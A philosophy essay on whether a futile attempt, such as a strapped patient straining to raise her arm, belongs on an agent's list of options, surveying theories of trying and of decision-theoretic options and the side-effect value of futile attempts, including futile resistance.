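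Ludwig (1995), in *Trying the Impossible*, sets out the problem behind this view. An attempt is always an attempt at something in particular, so something must make Sue's heaving an attempt to lift the weight rather than, say, a way of warming up. Adams answers that an activity counts as trying to do something if the agent intends to do it, the intention causes the activity in the right way, and the agent doesn't believe that the activity has no chance of succeeding. Without the belief requirement, it seems that Ludwig could try to fly across the Atlantic just by typing the abstract of his article.

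Ludwig replies with an example in which he takes up a challenge. A friend insists that Ludwig, a sedentary office worker who has never played softball, could hit a ball more than 50 metres if he tried. Ludwig is sure he can't, and he sets out to prove that he would fail even if he tried as hard as he could. He swings as hard as he can and, to his surprise, the ball goes 55 metres. Only pretending to try would not have met the challenge, so he must have been trying even while he was sure he would fail. If Adams were right, nobody who was really convinced of failure could take up such a challenge.

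He also thinks Adams's conditions count too many things as trying. Suppose the batter holds the bat still over the plate, intending to hit the ball 50 metres and not believing that this is hopeless. The batter still wouldn't be trying to hit it 50 metres. So not believing that one will fail can't be what turns an activity into an attempt.

Ludwig's own answer is that the agent must see the activity as *designed* to achieve the end. He points out that a defective wrench is still a wrench because it is close enough to one that works, but a steel ball made by mistake in the same factory is not. Similarly, turning the key counts as trying to start a car even if the driver thinks the battery is too weak, because only a small change to the situation as he sees it would make the action work. If he thinks the car has no engine, turning the key may not count, however much he wants to drive. Nor does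 typing count as Ludwig trying to fly across the Atlantic, because no small change to the situation as he sees it would let him cross the ocean that way.

### The severed arm and the burnt block

The closest match to the strapped patient is a pair of cases in which someone asks Ludwig to move his right arm. If he has lost the arm in a farm accident, he thinks nothing he does with the stump would count as trying to move it in the usual way, because the request presupposes an attached arm. If the arm is still attached but has nerve damage, he can try to move it even though he believes he will fail, provided he has a reason to. The strapped patient is like Ludwig in the second case, because her arm is attached and the ordinary way of raising it would work if the strap were loose. The men with tetraplegia who attempted to grip were in a similar position.

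Pollock gives an example in which trying does seem impossible. Someone shows you a wooden block, burns it up in an incinerator, and then asks you to paint it red. Nothing you could do would count as trying. Pollock attributes this to your beliefs, not to the state of the block. If the burning was a trick and the block is safe, you still can't try to paint it while you think it is gone. If the block really has burnt but you think it is sitting in front of paint sprayers, you can try to paint it by switching them on.

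On this last point, Pollock and Ludwig disagree. Ludwig says that even a man who wrongly believed that surgeons had reattached his arm could do nothing that counted as trying to move it in the usual way. Pollock's verdict seems more plausible, since a person who throws the switch has surely tried to paint the block, however little there is left to paint. (Pollock is himself unsure whether someone who knows that his finger has been amputated can try to wiggle it.)

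Pollock's explanation of the burnt block gives Adams little support, even though the case looks like good evidence for him. Pollock says that trying to do anything more complicated than a simple movement consists in trying to carry out a plan. A painter who believes the block is ash has no plan for painting it, so his certainty of failure leaves him with nothing to do. The patient still knows how to raise an arm, whatever she believes about the strap, so there is something she can do even though she is certain it will fail.

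### The brick wall

Holguín and Lederman give the most thorough case that what someone believes doesn't limit what she can try to do. They begin with someone who is certain that a brick wall won't fall, however hard she pushes it. It seems to them that she can try to push it over, perhaps for exercise or to prove that she isn't strong enough. Their opponents, including Adams, reply that she is only pretending to try, or acting as if she were trying.

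Holguín and Lederman consider someone who appears to try to topple a wall, though she is certain she will fail. They ask what she would say if the wall unexpectedly fell. "I was only pretending to try" would be a strange explanation. She would more naturally admit that she had been trying, but only because she was sure it wouldn't work. And if one of her purposes is to show the shareholders of a wall-building company that nobody can topple the wall, only pretending to try would make the demonstration a fraud.

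Holguín and Lederman also point out that anyone who is trying as hard as she can to do something is trying to do it, and that it is especially natural to tell a person to try as hard as she can when everybody knows she can't succeed. Their remaining argument against the pretence theory is that if listeners silently reinterpreted "she is trying to push it over" as "she is acting as if she were trying", they should be equally willing to reinterpret "she has decided to push it over". Holguín and Lederman hear the remark about deciding as wrong and the one about trying as fine, so they think the theory's defenders need to explain why listeners reinterpret only one of the verbs. This is the weakest of their arguments, because participants in the experiments were quite ready to say that people had decided to do the impossible.

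If someone asks you to try to lift a rock while staying still, you may not know how to begin. Holguín and Lederman think this is because you haven't thought of a way to try. Most people find it easy to try when they are asked to lift the rock using only their minds. They stare at the rock, scrunch up their faces and imagine it rising. They are no more confident of success than before, so they had been held back by not knowing what to do, rather than by believing they would fail.

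This explanation goes further than the one Pollock gives for the block, and it is less convincing in extreme cases. One could stare at the ashes and imagine them turning into a red block, but many people would hesitate to call that trying to paint the block. Ludwig would probably say that the situation in which staring works is too far from the situation as the agent sees it. Holguín and Lederman themselves allow that nobody could try to prove that a certain number is prime if it has more digits than there are atoms in the universe, because nobody could get the number in mind in a suitable way. But a proof that something is impossible doesn't prevent someone from trying it. A teacher who knows that nobody can trisect a 60° angle with a straightedge and compass can still try to do so in front of a class.

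They also deliberately use "try" in a permissive sense. In that sense, a person who bought plane tickets to Nepal and then had to cancel the trip has tried to climb Everest, though telling a stranger so would be misleading. Adams could answer that he uses the word in a more demanding sense, which involves a real commitment to success, and it may well have both uses.

### Straining against the strap

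Most of these arguments carry over to the strapped patient, and several are easier to accept in her case. Suppose a nurse wants to check the strap and asks her to raise her arm as hard as she can. She pulls with all her strength, certain that the strap will hold, but the buckle gives way and her arm flies up and rings the bell. It would be odd for her to say that she hadn't been trying to raise it. She also doesn't need a trick like the one with the rock, because she can try to raise her arm the way she always has.

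If Adams is right about the word, and the patient is only acting as if she were trying, this makes surprisingly little difference to her list. She can still contract the muscles that normally raise her arm, as hard as she likes, and it will hurt just as much. We could rename the row "strain as if to raise the right arm", and it would still score −1. What she can't do is replace the effort with a feeble imitation, since that would neither hurt in the same way nor show the nurse anything about the strap. Adams's argument is therefore a reason to describe the option more carefully, but not to delete it. (Whether tryings are the right things to count as options in general is a further question.)

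Ludwig's view raises a subtler problem, because he thinks that a person who believes an aim impossible can try for it only if she has some other reason to try. He imagines having designed, but never built, a device that would start his car when he whistled. He can't now whistle in order to start the car, since he knows that whistling won't start it and he has nothing else to gain. If he had built the device but thought the battery was dead, and a friend insisted that it wasn't, he could whistle to try to start the car and prove the friend wrong. (The battery case is also closer to one in which whistling would work, but Ludwig considers the reason more important.)

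In the original example, the patient wants only to ring the bell, and straining brings her nothing but pain. On Ludwig's view, it seems that she could not try to raise her arm, so her table would have no row for trying. But this makes it hard to list her options before ranking them. She also has no reason to pull out the drip, yet nobody concludes that she is unable to. We work out an option's value to find out whether there is any reason to take it, so it is better to say that she could strain against the strap but has no reason to. Even on Ludwig's view, she could try once the nurse had asked her to test the strap.

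## Which theories of options keep a futile attempt on the list?

The hospital patient can strain against the strap while certain that it will hold, but that alone doesn't make straining one of her options. Theorists disagree about what options are, and the candidates include propositions, decisions, muscle movements, policies and labels that describe nothing. A satisfactory theory should keep "raise the right arm" off the patient's list, because that entry made her worst option look like her best. It should also include an entry for the straining, which she could do, and score it at −1.

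### Propositions she can make true

Jeffrey's options are the propositions that an agent can make true if she pleases. They rightly include the attempt and exclude the success, but they also include too much. The patient can make it true that she does something with one of her arms, that she pulls gently, or that she pulls with all her strength. A gentle pull hurts less than a hard one, so the attempt has no definite value until someone decides how finely to divide up what she can do.

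In 1981, David Lewis divided an agent's options as finely as her control allows. The options form a partition, a set of propositions exactly one of which must be true. The agent can make any member true at will, but she can't at will make true anything more specific than a member. The patient's partition would presumably contain an entry for each way of straining that she can control, one for each way of lifting her left arm, and one for lying still.

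Schwarz, in *What are our options?*, argues that Lewis's definition can't be right. Caesar crossed the Rubicon, and nobody can change that now. So if Schwarz can raise his hand at will, he can also make it true at will that he raises his hand and Caesar crossed the Rubicon. This conjunction is more specific than "I raise my hand", so the definition excludes "I raise my hand" as an option. The same reasoning adds Caesar's crossing to everything else Schwarz could do. None of his options then covers the possibility that Caesar didn't cross, so they don't form a partition.

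As Schwarz points out, the extra detail does no harm if the agent is certain of it, so "I strain and the strap holds" would be a fine option for the patient. Facts she is unsure of cause problems. Suppose that having the nurse see the lamp would be worth 8 to her, and there is a 50% chance that the nurse is in the corridor and will see it, so lighting the lamp is worth 4. If the nurse is there, the patient can make it true at will that she lights the lamp while the nurse is in the corridor. With that conjunction on the list, lighting the lamp would score 8, as if she knew where the nurse was. Taken literally, Lewis's definition leaves her with no options at all, so straining is not on the list either.

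Schwarz's repair forbids any option that implies a fact the agent can neither change nor be certain of. This restores "I strain" and "I lift my left arm". But Schwarz later found that a repair along these lines is still too weak. Suppose Bob faces a button that may be a light switch. He will win a prize if he presses it and it is one, or if he leaves it alone and it isn't. The button is in fact a light switch, so by pressing it Bob can apparently make it true that he presses the button if and only if it is a light switch. This puts a success description back on the list, because supposing that Bob does this means supposing that he wins the prize, however little he knows about the button.

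### How certain must she be?

Under Jordan Howard Sobel's restriction, as Schwarz formulates it, a proposition is an option only if the agent has a credence of 1 that she can make it true. The patient is certain that she can strain and certain that she can't raise the arm, so the restriction correctly keeps straining on her list of options and excludes raising the arm.

Sobel's requirement is too lax in other cases. Someone may know that one of two berries is a blueberry and the other a poisonous tutsan berry, but not which is which. She can be certain that some decision open to her would lead to her eating the blueberry, so "eat the blueberry" meets the requirement. Van Inwagen's man in the room with two doors could likewise be certain that he can leave by the unlocked one. Schwarz considers a different requirement, that the agent could become certain of the option merely by deciding on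 it. This excludes both options, since deciding doesn't reveal which berry is safe or which door is unlocked.

Both demands are also too strict for real people. A real patient can't completely rule out that she is having a stroke and has lost the use of her right shoulder. If a one-in-a-million doubt of that kind disqualifies the straining, a similar doubt about her left arm disqualifies the lamp. A demand for certainty therefore offers no way of removing futile options in particular. (Sobel also stipulated that a rational agent is certain she can do something only if she really can. Schwarz asks why anyone should accept this, given how much Sobel's agents have to be certain of.)

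### Hedden's decisions

Hedden wants a theory of options that suits the "ought" that depends on a person's beliefs. In this sense, someone with good reason to think that some pills will relieve a friend's headache ought to hand them over, even if they are really rat poison. Hedden expects this "ought" to guide people, support praise and criticism of them, and predict what they will do if they are rational.

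He derives three requirements from these uses. A person must be able to take each of her options (the ability requirement) and must believe that she can (the belief requirement). Finally, anyone with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options, so options depend only on mental states.

Hedden supports this last requirement with a variation on Raging Creek. Jane can ford the creek. Her doppelgänger, Twin Jane, has exactly the same beliefs and desires but can't ford hers. If fording were an option only for Jane, then Jane ought to ford the creek and Twin Jane ought to turn back, although neither could tell which applied to her. If both turned back, we would have to criticise Jane and approve of her twin for the same behaviour. We would also have to predict that two people with identical minds would act differently. The strapped patient could likewise have a doppelgänger with the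 same beliefs and desires, whose strap a porter has unbuckled without anyone noticing.

Ordinary actions can't meet all three requirements. If options are whatever a person can do, fording is an option for Jane even though she doubts she can do it. If they are whatever a person believes she can do, someone with a false belief may be required to do the impossible. If they are whatever a person knows she can do, two people with the same beliefs can have different options, because only true beliefs can be knowledge. Hedden concludes that a person's options at a given moment are the decisions she can make then. He treats each option as deciding to do a certain thing and nothing else, so that the options don't overlap.

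On this view, the consequences of a decision count even when they don't come from the act itself. Hedden imagines someone who would like to stay home from church but believes God punishes people for deciding to stay home, though not for oversleeping. If she would probably stay home by oversleeping, staying home may look attractive, but deciding to stay home does not. Pollock thinks such consequences can be irrelevant. In his example, his decision to run for Congress might anger his wife even though she would be excited once he was running, and he doesn't think her anger bears on whether he should run. Hedden could reply that the anger and the excitement would both follow from the decision, so both should count.

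A strap doesn't stop anyone from deciding, so the patient's list of options depends on which decisions a person can make when she is sure she will fail. Hedden doesn't settle this, because he thinks his theory works on any attractive view of the matter. The table is based on the assumption that the patient can try.

| Which decisions can a person make? | Can she decide to raise her right arm? | Can she decide to try to raise it? |
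|---|---|---|
| Any that she doesn't believe would be ineffective (Bratman's view, as Hedden applies it) | No | Yes |
| Only those that she believes would be effective | No | Yes |
| Any at all (one reading of Anscombe) | Yes | Yes |
| Only those that neither her beliefs nor a deep aversion rules out | No | Yes, unless she dreads the pain too much |

If she can make both decisions, each leads directly to the same straining and scores −1. On Bratman's view, the attempt stays on the list only because she can decide *to try*. She expects that decision to be effective because she would try.

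### Demons and sudden death

Hedden's requirements conflict if something outside a person's mind can prevent a decision. In an example from Harry Frankfurt, a demon monitors someone's brain and will strike him down if he is about to make a particular decision. He can't make that decision, but someone with the same mind and no demon can. Hedden replies that a person in this position is no longer subject to the demands of rationality, so there is nothing he ought to do.

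Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, thinks this excuses too much. A man with savings can decide to invest them, spend them on lottery tickets, or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel would stop him from choosing the woodchipper but otherwise leaves him alone. He buys the lottery tickets, so the angel does nothing. Surely he ought to have invested the money, and the angel's presence doesn't excuse him.

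Hedden later limited his reply to demons that would block whatever looks best to the person. Koon then replaces the angel with an imp who would prevent the man from deciding to invest. Choosing the woodchipper over the lottery tickets would still be irrational, so the man remains subject to the demands of rationality, and his options depend on the imp. Koon admits the awkward result that if the man freely buys lottery tickets, unaware that he couldn't have invested, he has taken his best option and escapes criticism.

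Koon also argues that the ability requirement and the requirement that options depend only on mental states together leave everyone without options:

1. Anyone could have a duplicate, identical in mind, who dies in the next instant.
2. Making a decision takes time, so the duplicate can't make one.
3. By the ability requirement, the duplicate has no options.
4. If options depend on mental states alone, the original person has none either.

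Hedden has said elsewhere that ideally rational agents wouldn't need time to decide. But Koon objects that on Hedden's view ordinary people would have no options, which is much worse than being imperfectly rational. Koon keeps the ability requirement, since without it people would be at fault for failing to cure cancer, and concludes that options depend partly on the outside world.

He thinks the doppelgänger case seemed to show otherwise because Twin Jane may be wrong about what she can do, but she would be just as wrong if Jane didn't exist. Hedden really wants people never to be mistaken about their options. A theory that ties options to abilities can't guarantee this, because abilities depend on what happens next.

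The sudden-death argument succeeds against the requirements as Hedden states them, but a small change to them would avoid it. Schwarz suggests in *The Mystery of Agency* that someone deliberating need only be sure what she could choose if she survives and can still act. The doomed duplicate has options in this conditional sense. In any case, sudden death removes all of a person's options at once, so it gives no reason to single out the futile ones.

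### A list of muscle movements

Since Koon no longer needs options to be mental, he lets them be bodily movements. He starts with the smallest units a person can consciously control, usually single muscles or mental faculties. An atomic movement specifies exactly what she does with one unit over the next short interval, and an option assigns an atomic movement to every unit at once. Setting off for Damascus with the left foot first is therefore a different option from setting off with the right. Koon accepts that the list of options will be far too long to write out, and he suspects this is true of any theory worked out in enough detail.

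No combination on the strapped patient's list includes her right arm going up. But she can tense the muscles that would normally raise it, so many combinations include that tension, with slightly different scores depending on how hard she pulls. Her attempt therefore stays on the list, although its description includes no aim. Someone whose arm muscles didn't respond at all might still attempt to move the arm, as the men with tetraplegia attempted to grip, but that attempt would be on Koon's list only if it counted as something the person did with a mental faculty.

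A person can also doubt that her muscles will respond. If the patient thought her shoulder might be paralysed, treating "tense the shoulder" as an option would assume that it wasn't, and the option would get the same undeserved credit as Schwarz's raised arms. Koon recognises this kind of difficulty and reports that it led Hedden to give up the belief requirement. For example, someone might believe, without being certain, that she can walk a tightrope across a canyon. If she is right, walking it could count as her best option, and she might be at fault for sensibly staying off the rope.

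### Trying if one can

Pollock calls an action infallibly performable if the agent is certain to be able to try it and certain to succeed if she does. He thinks no action, not even trying, meets both conditions, because a choice always comes at least slightly before the act and something can go wrong in between. In a war game, for example, a player may plan to attack with an aeroplane, but if the opponent destroys it first, the player can't even try.

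Pollock therefore looks for a way to score ordinary actions that accounts for the chance that you can't try them. Multiplying the expected utility of trying by the probability of being able to try doesn't work. Suppose you will get $10 whatever you do. Action A would bring you another $10, but you have only a 50% chance of being able to try it. Action B would certainly bring you another $1. A is clearly better, but it scores 0.5 × 20 = 10, and B scores 11. A's score wrongly halves the $10 you would get anyway. Subtracting the value of doing nothing before multiplying corrects this, giving 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5 for A and 1 × (11 − 10) = 1 for B.

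One more correction is necessary. Suppose you have a one-in-a-million chance of winning a $20 bill, and you consider turning the bill around in your hand. You can try this only if you have won, so trying goes with having $20. Doing nothing has an expected value of almost zero, because you probably haven't won. The difference makes a pointless gesture look valuable. Pollock's solution is to compare trying with doing nothing *given that you are able to try*. In both cases you have the bill, so the difference is zero. His measure, which we can call M, is:

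M(A) = P(can try A) × [EU(try A) − EU(null | can try A)]

The formula looks contrived, but Pollock shows that it has a simple meaning. Consider the policy of trying A if you can and doing nothing if you can't. Its expected utility is:

EU(policy) = P(can try) × EU(try A) + P(can't try) × EU(null | can't try)

The null option can be split up in the same way:

EU(null) = P(can try) × EU(null | can try) + P(can't try) × EU(null | can't try)

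If we subtract EU(null) from EU(policy), the terms for being unable to try cancel out, leaving M(A). Ranking actions by M is therefore the same as ranking policies of the form "try if you can".

The patient is sure that she can try to raise her right arm, so M is 1 × (−1 − 0) = −1, which is the correct result. If Adams were right that nobody can try to do what she believes is impossible, the probability that she can try would be zero. Pollock stipulates that M is 0 in that case, so trying to raise the arm would tie with lying still, and the pain would be assigned to a separate option, straining.

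The stipulated 0 causes trouble when everything the agent can do is worse than doing nothing. Suppose the lamp is broken, the patient's left arm is sore so that lifting it is worth −2, and straining is still worth −1. If someone adds "paint the burnt block" to the list, it scores 0 because she can't even try to do it, and it ties with lying still. The tie is harmless, because "paint the block if you can" tells her to lie still if she can't.

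But Pollock doesn't assume that the null option is always on the list. If a doctor insists that the patient move one arm or the other, the patient's list contains straining (−1), lifting the left arm (−2), and painting the block (0). Painting the block ranks highest, and following the policy would mean lying still, which the doctor has ruled out.

Deleting actions that she has no chance of trying isn't enough. If she had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being able to try something worth 5, it would score 0.005 and still beat straining. The policy needs a fallback that she can carry out. Pollock mentions policies of the form "do A if P and do B if not", and one of these solves the problem. "Paint the block if you can, and otherwise strain" is worth −1, the same as straining. With the one-in-a-thousand chance, the same kind of policy is worth 0.001 × 5 + 0.999 × (−1) = −0.994, which is slightly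 better than straining, as it should be.

In *Options for Decision Theory*, Mullen (2018) makes a similar proposal about decisions. Brenda wants to ford a creek but suspects that a demon will strike her down just as she is about to decide to. As in Schwarz's case, the option "decide to ford the creek" leaves out the demon, because Brenda makes that decision only if the demon doesn't strike first. Mullen replaces this option with the conditional "if Brenda were able to decide to ford the creek, she would decide to."

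When there is no such doubt, Mullen takes an agent's options to be the decisions she is certain she can make. He adds that she ought to do as much as she can of the best one, in case her certainty is mistaken. Deciding to try would then be on the patient's list, as long as she is certain she can make that decision.

### Commands that stay on the list

Jeffrey's marksman raises a further difficulty for anyone who describes options in words. Under Schwarz's version of the ability requirement, each option must be something that a decision open to the agent would make true. His cover condition adds that, for anything she can bring about, there must be an option that would bring it about if she chose it. The marksman controls his rifle so finely that the cover condition requires thousands of options.

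"Shoot at the target" describes nearly all of the shooter's options. Specifying the exact forces in his joints would distinguish them, but he doesn't know what those forces are. If someone offered him a prize for deciding on one exact configuration, he wouldn't be irrational for failing to win it. Ordinary descriptions are therefore either too vague to tell his options apart or too precise for him to be certain which one he is choosing. Replacing "shoot" with "decide to shoot" or "try to hit the target" doesn't help.

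Schwarz's solution is to label the options without describing them. He assigns an arbitrary label, say X, to each command that the robot's decision module can send. The robot can choose X, and it learns what tends to happen when it does. At first it may expect that choosing X will make it move left with probability 0.8 and stay where it is with probability 0.2. When it learns that the floor may be slippery, both probabilities might change to 0.5, but the option is still X.

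Jeffrey came close to this when he proposed that an option could be a kind of gamble, such as moving left with probability 0.8. But the robot needs a way to work out which gambles are open to it. It can do this using the labels and what it has learned about them.

In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz considers a robot whose left arm is next to a wall. The signal that normally lifts the arm now presses it against the wall. This may be a good or a terrible idea, depending on the robot's goals, so Schwarz counts sending the signal as an option.

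The patient's case works the same way. Let R label the command that usually raises her right arm. R leads to the bell if the strap is loose and to pain if it holds, so it always scores the same as the attempt. R stays on the list, with a score of −1, even when she is certain that the strap will hold.

Schwarz allows us to say "trying to lift the arm" as shorthand for choosing whichever command the agent expects to lift it. Strictly, this shorthand doesn't fit the patient, who doesn't expect any command to raise her right arm. For her, it would have to mean choosing the command that *normally* raises the arm. But R is on her list whatever we call it, so its place there doesn't depend on whether Adams or Ludwig is right about the word "try".

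Demons remain a problem for Schwarz. If a demon would block a command, the command's label is still on the agent's list even though she can't choose it, which conflicts with his own ability requirement. Schwarz also imagines a demon who makes a person decide to turn left whenever it notices that she is about to decide to turn right, and vice versa. Even a perfectly rational person with good reason to turn left would turn right, so she wouldn't take the option with the highest expected utility. He prefers to restrict decision theory to agents who fully control their decisions.

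He later adds a practical reason for ignoring demons. A robot that suspected a demon might block X would have to consider *trying* to choose X, then whether a demon might block the trying, and so on. It does better to assume that all its commands are available.

Koon would object that the man with the imp is still irrational if he picks the woodchipper. With labels, we can at least easily explain why, since the woodchipper ranks below the lottery tickets whatever the imp does. We can also criticise him for buying lottery tickets when he thought he could invest, which Koon's own theory doesn't allow. The drawback is that his list then contains something he can't choose.

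Labels would be useless for giving advice, and Schwarz doesn't suggest writing them in decision tables. When the chance of failure matters, he recommends describing the decision or intention instead. For the patient, "try to raise the right arm" is about the closest English description of R.

### Attempts that cannot fail

Holguín and Lederman offer a different reason for treating attempts as options. Many theorists want options to be things that a person can't try and fail to do. Raising an arm doesn't qualify, but Holguín and Lederman argue that trying to raise one does, because anyone who tries to try to do something thereby tries to do it. If someone asked whether you had tried to lift a rock with your mind, it would be odd to answer, "No, but I tried to try," because it is hard to see how you could have failed to try.

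This matters because, even if you always succeeded when you tried to do something, you could still fail to do it if you could try to try without getting as far as trying. If trying to try is simply trying, there is no earlier stage at which to fail.

The argument depends on their earlier claim that people can try to do what they believe impossible. Suppose that claim were false, and consider someone who knows that nobody can square a circle but wrongly thinks she can try to. She couldn't try to square a circle, but she could apparently try to try, so an attempt at trying could fail after all.

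If Holguín and Lederman are right, the attempt can be one of the patient's options however certain she is that the strap will hold. But they don't claim that people are always able to try. Someone might have a chip in her brain that causes a fatal stroke whenever she is about to try something. In Pollock's terms, they have shown that trying is certain to succeed if one tries to try, but not that one is certain to be able to. Pollock therefore still needs the probability that one is able to try. They also don't say how finely to divide attempts, which matters to the marksman and, on a smaller scale, to a patient who can pull gently or hard.

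Douglas Portmore, in a paper also called *What Are Our Options?*, argues that an agent's options at a given time are the actions that are then "scrupulously securable" by her. Roughly, these are actions she would be led to do by attitudes she is able to have at that time. Nothing the patient could intend would raise her right arm, but intending to strain would make her strain, so the attempt should count as an option on his view too.

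### The verdicts

None of these theorists removes the attempt from the patient's list on the ground that it will fail. When the attempt does drop off the list, it is for another reason, such as a doubt about her muscles or a fault in the definition.

| Theory | Is trying to raise the strapped arm an option? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey: propositions the agent can make true | Yes | She can make it true that she tries |
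| Lewis: the most detailed propositions she can make true | No, if taken literally | Nothing is an option if there is any fact that she can't change and is unsure of |
| Sobel: propositions she is certain she can make true | Yes, if she is certain that she can strain | The slightest doubt about her body would remove it, and the lamp too |
| Hedden: decisions | Yes, as a decision to try | The strap doesn't prevent decisions, though extreme dread of the pain might |
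| Koon: combinations of small movements | Yes, as muscle tension | Complete paralysis of the arm would probably remove it |
| Pollock: policies of trying if one can | Yes, at −1 | She is sure that she can try; if she couldn't, the score would be 0 |
| Mullen: decisions she is certain she can make | Yes, as a decision to try | If she doubted that she could decide, a conditional would replace it |
| Schwarz: labels for commands | Yes | The strap changes what she expects from the command, not whether she can choose it |
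| Holguín and Lederman: attempts | Yes | Certainty of failure doesn't prevent trying |
| Portmore: securable actions | Probably | Intending to strain would make her strain |

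## When is a futile attempt worth making for its side effects?

The patient's attempt to raise her right arm scores −1, so keeping it on the list of options doesn't change what she does. But it scores −1 only because straining causes her pain and does her no good. Other futile attempts have good side effects, and a few are better than anything else the agent could do.

### Goals, costs and side effects

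When he assesses an action, Pollock counts the goals it achieves, the cost of carrying it out, and any side effects that are neither goals nor normal costs. Effort and pain have counted as side effects until now, but the sum is easier to follow if they have their own entry:

EU(try) = s × G − C + E

s is the agent's credence that the attempt will succeed, G is the value of achieving the aim, C is the expected cost of the attempt, and E is the expected value of its other side effects. G, C and E are measured relative to the null option, which is worth 0. If the cost or the side effects depend on whether the attempt succeeds, C and E are averages over success and failure.

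We can see why C has to stay outside the multiplication by adding our own numbers to Pollock's example of the boulder and pry bar. Suppose a gardener values moving the boulder at 20 and thinks he has a one-in-four chance of moving it. The energy he uses leaning on the bar lowers the attempt's value by 4. Leaning on it also carries a one-in-ten chance of a pulled back muscle, which would be worth −30, so the risk lowers the value by another 3. The attempt is therefore worth 0.25 × 20 − 7 = −2, and he should leave the boulder alone.

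He bears the strain whether or not the attempt succeeds, so the full 7 should be subtracted after the 20 is multiplied by the chance of success. Subtracting it first, to get 20 − 7 = 13, and then multiplying by the one-in-four chance counts only a quarter of the strain. That gives 3.25, which favors going out with the pry bar.

The shortcut also leaves out the good side effects of a futile attempt. If the gardener values the exercise at 9, an attempt that is certain to fail is worth 9 − 7 = 2. The shortcut gives it a value of 0 because it multiplies everything by the chance of success.

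For any futile attempt, s is zero, so the formula reduces to E − C. The attempt is better than doing nothing if its side effects are worth more than it costs, and it is the best option if E − C is higher than the score of every other option.

### A sensor in the strap

Suppose the patient's strap contains a sensor that brings the nurse with probability p when she pulls against it. Her arm will still stay down and the bell won't ring, but a visit from the nurse is worth 10, as much as ringing the bell. Straining now scores 10p − 1. We assume she can't strain and light the lamp at the same time.

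| Probability that the sensor brings the nurse | Try to raise the right arm | Lift the left arm | Loss if the attempt is off the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 5 |

The attempt is better than lighting the lamp when p is above 0.5. At p = 0.7, a rule that removed every option with an unreachable aim would leave her lighting the lamp, which is worth 4, instead of making the attempt, which is worth 6.

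A court dismissed a lawsuit by Timothy Booth, a prisoner in Pennsylvania, because he had skipped an appeal that could not itself have won him any money. He alleged that prison officers had assaulted him and denied him medical attention. The prison's grievance system could address such complaints but could not award money. When the prison authority denied his first complaint, he sued instead of appealing within the system, asking for money and other relief, such as a transfer to another prison. But American law lets prisoners sue over prison conditions only after they have exhausted the available administrative remedies. By the time an appeals court ruled, Booth was asking only for money. In *Booth v. Churner* (2001), the Supreme Court held unanimously that he still had to complete the grievance process, even though it could not give him what he wanted. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals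 court, later cited the case as rejecting any exception for futility.

An appeal within the prison system could not itself have won the prisoner money, but it would have kept open a claim for several hundred thousand dollars. However, the Supreme Court recognised that a prisoner has nothing to exhaust if the grievance process has no authority to provide any relief.

### Has the patient changed her aim?

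Someone might object that a patient who strains to set off the sensor is now trying to call the nurse rather than ring the bell. That may well work, so her option isn't futile.

This is a fair point about the word, since futility depends on the aim, but it doesn't help anyone draw up the list. The patient has to decide whether to cross out the entry "try to raise the right arm", which scores 10p − 1 whichever aim she has. She can discover that it would serve another aim only by looking at its other effects, and a rule that deleted it for failing at the first aim would stop her from looking.

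The second aim can also depend on a real attempt at the first. For example, a person who pushes a brick wall to prove that she can't topple it has to try to topple it, even though the attempt is futile.

Doctors and patients' families have a version of this dispute in practice. According to the review *Medical futility and its challenges*, whether a treatment is futile depends on its goal, and people disagree about what the goal is and who gets to set it. Physicians can judge by themselves that resuscitation won't restart a ruptured heart, but not whether a few more days of life are worth having, which depends on what the patient and the family value.

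### Exercise and proof

The simplest benefit of a futile attempt is exercise, which comes from the effort itself and needs no audience. An attempt can also produce something useful. Holguín and Lederman point out that someone might try to trisect the 60° angle to see how close she can get, or to gain intuition for a new proof that it can't be done.

An attempt meant to show that something can't be done is different, because success would defeat its purpose. Holguín and Lederman cite Elon Musk's request that an assistant "try to break the window" of Tesla's supposedly bulletproof Cybertruck. The glass cracked, but Musk presumably wanted the attempt to fail, so G was negative for him. When failure is certain, s × G is zero whether G is 10 or −1,000, so an agent can have good reason to make a futile attempt at something she would hate to achieve.

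### Resistance without hope of success

Many philosophers of self-defence hold that a victim may harm an attacker only if doing so can avert the attack and no less harmful means would work. This seems to imply that a victim with no chance of stopping an assault may not even scratch the attacker's face. Yet few people can believe that slave revolts and ghetto uprisings were wrong because they were hopeless. Flanigan (2023) calls this the puzzle of futile resistance in *Futile Resistance as Protest*.

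The most influential answer, from Daniel Statman, is that the victim is defending her honour, which the attacker also threatens. Jeff McMahan prefers to speak of dignity and Helen Frowe of moral standing. Like saying that the patient is calling the nurse, this replaces an aim that will fail with one that can succeed. It may make success too easy. If fighting back is enough to defend one's honour, every victim who fights back succeeds, and the requirement no longer excludes anything.

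Flanigan has other objections. People can lose their honour, so a victim who had already lost hers would have nothing to defend. Dignity and moral standing are supposed to be things nobody can lose, so it is unclear how violence could protect them. And if an insult to someone's standing is serious enough to justify breaking the attacker's arm, it should also make ordinary assaults more serious. Their victims could then use considerably more force than most people think is proportionate.

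Flanigan argues instead that futile resistance is a protest, and that it is justified when it is a fitting response to the wrong, as gratitude is to kindness. The main example is Frederick Douglass's fight with Covey, a "slave breaker". When Covey asked whether he meant to keep resisting, Douglass replied that he did, "come what might". Covey failed to beat him and never harmed him again, so the resistance wasn't futile. But Douglass was committed to it whether or not it worked, and Flanigan thinks it would have been just as fitting if he had lost.

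Resistance can be valuable as a signal, which works by changing what somebody believes, or as an expression, which can matter even if it changes nobody's mind. Statman says that victims who resist show the aggressor, themselves and any audience that they are not passive objects, and this could make the next aggressor hesitate. Flanigan quotes Thomas Hill's view that what makes symbolic protest commendable is "not intended results but the underlying values expressed".

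Signals fit easily into E, but it is less obvious that expressions do. A person who cares about having refused can rank "beaten after fighting back" above "beaten after giving in", and her expected utility then includes the refusal like anything else she wants. Flanigan would object to treating the moral justification this way, because on Flanigan's view what is fitting is neither a kind of value nor a duty. If that is right, an expected utility calculation may leave out a reason to resist. But this weakens the case for deleting the option, since its low score would be incomplete.

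None of this shows that resisting is wise. In *Against the Odds*, Lang imagines a small, peaceful country invaded by a powerful neighbour, and says its resistance might be unwise but is hard to call immoral. Fighting back can bring reprisals, which belong in C, and Flanigan holds that victims may stay passive to avoid them.

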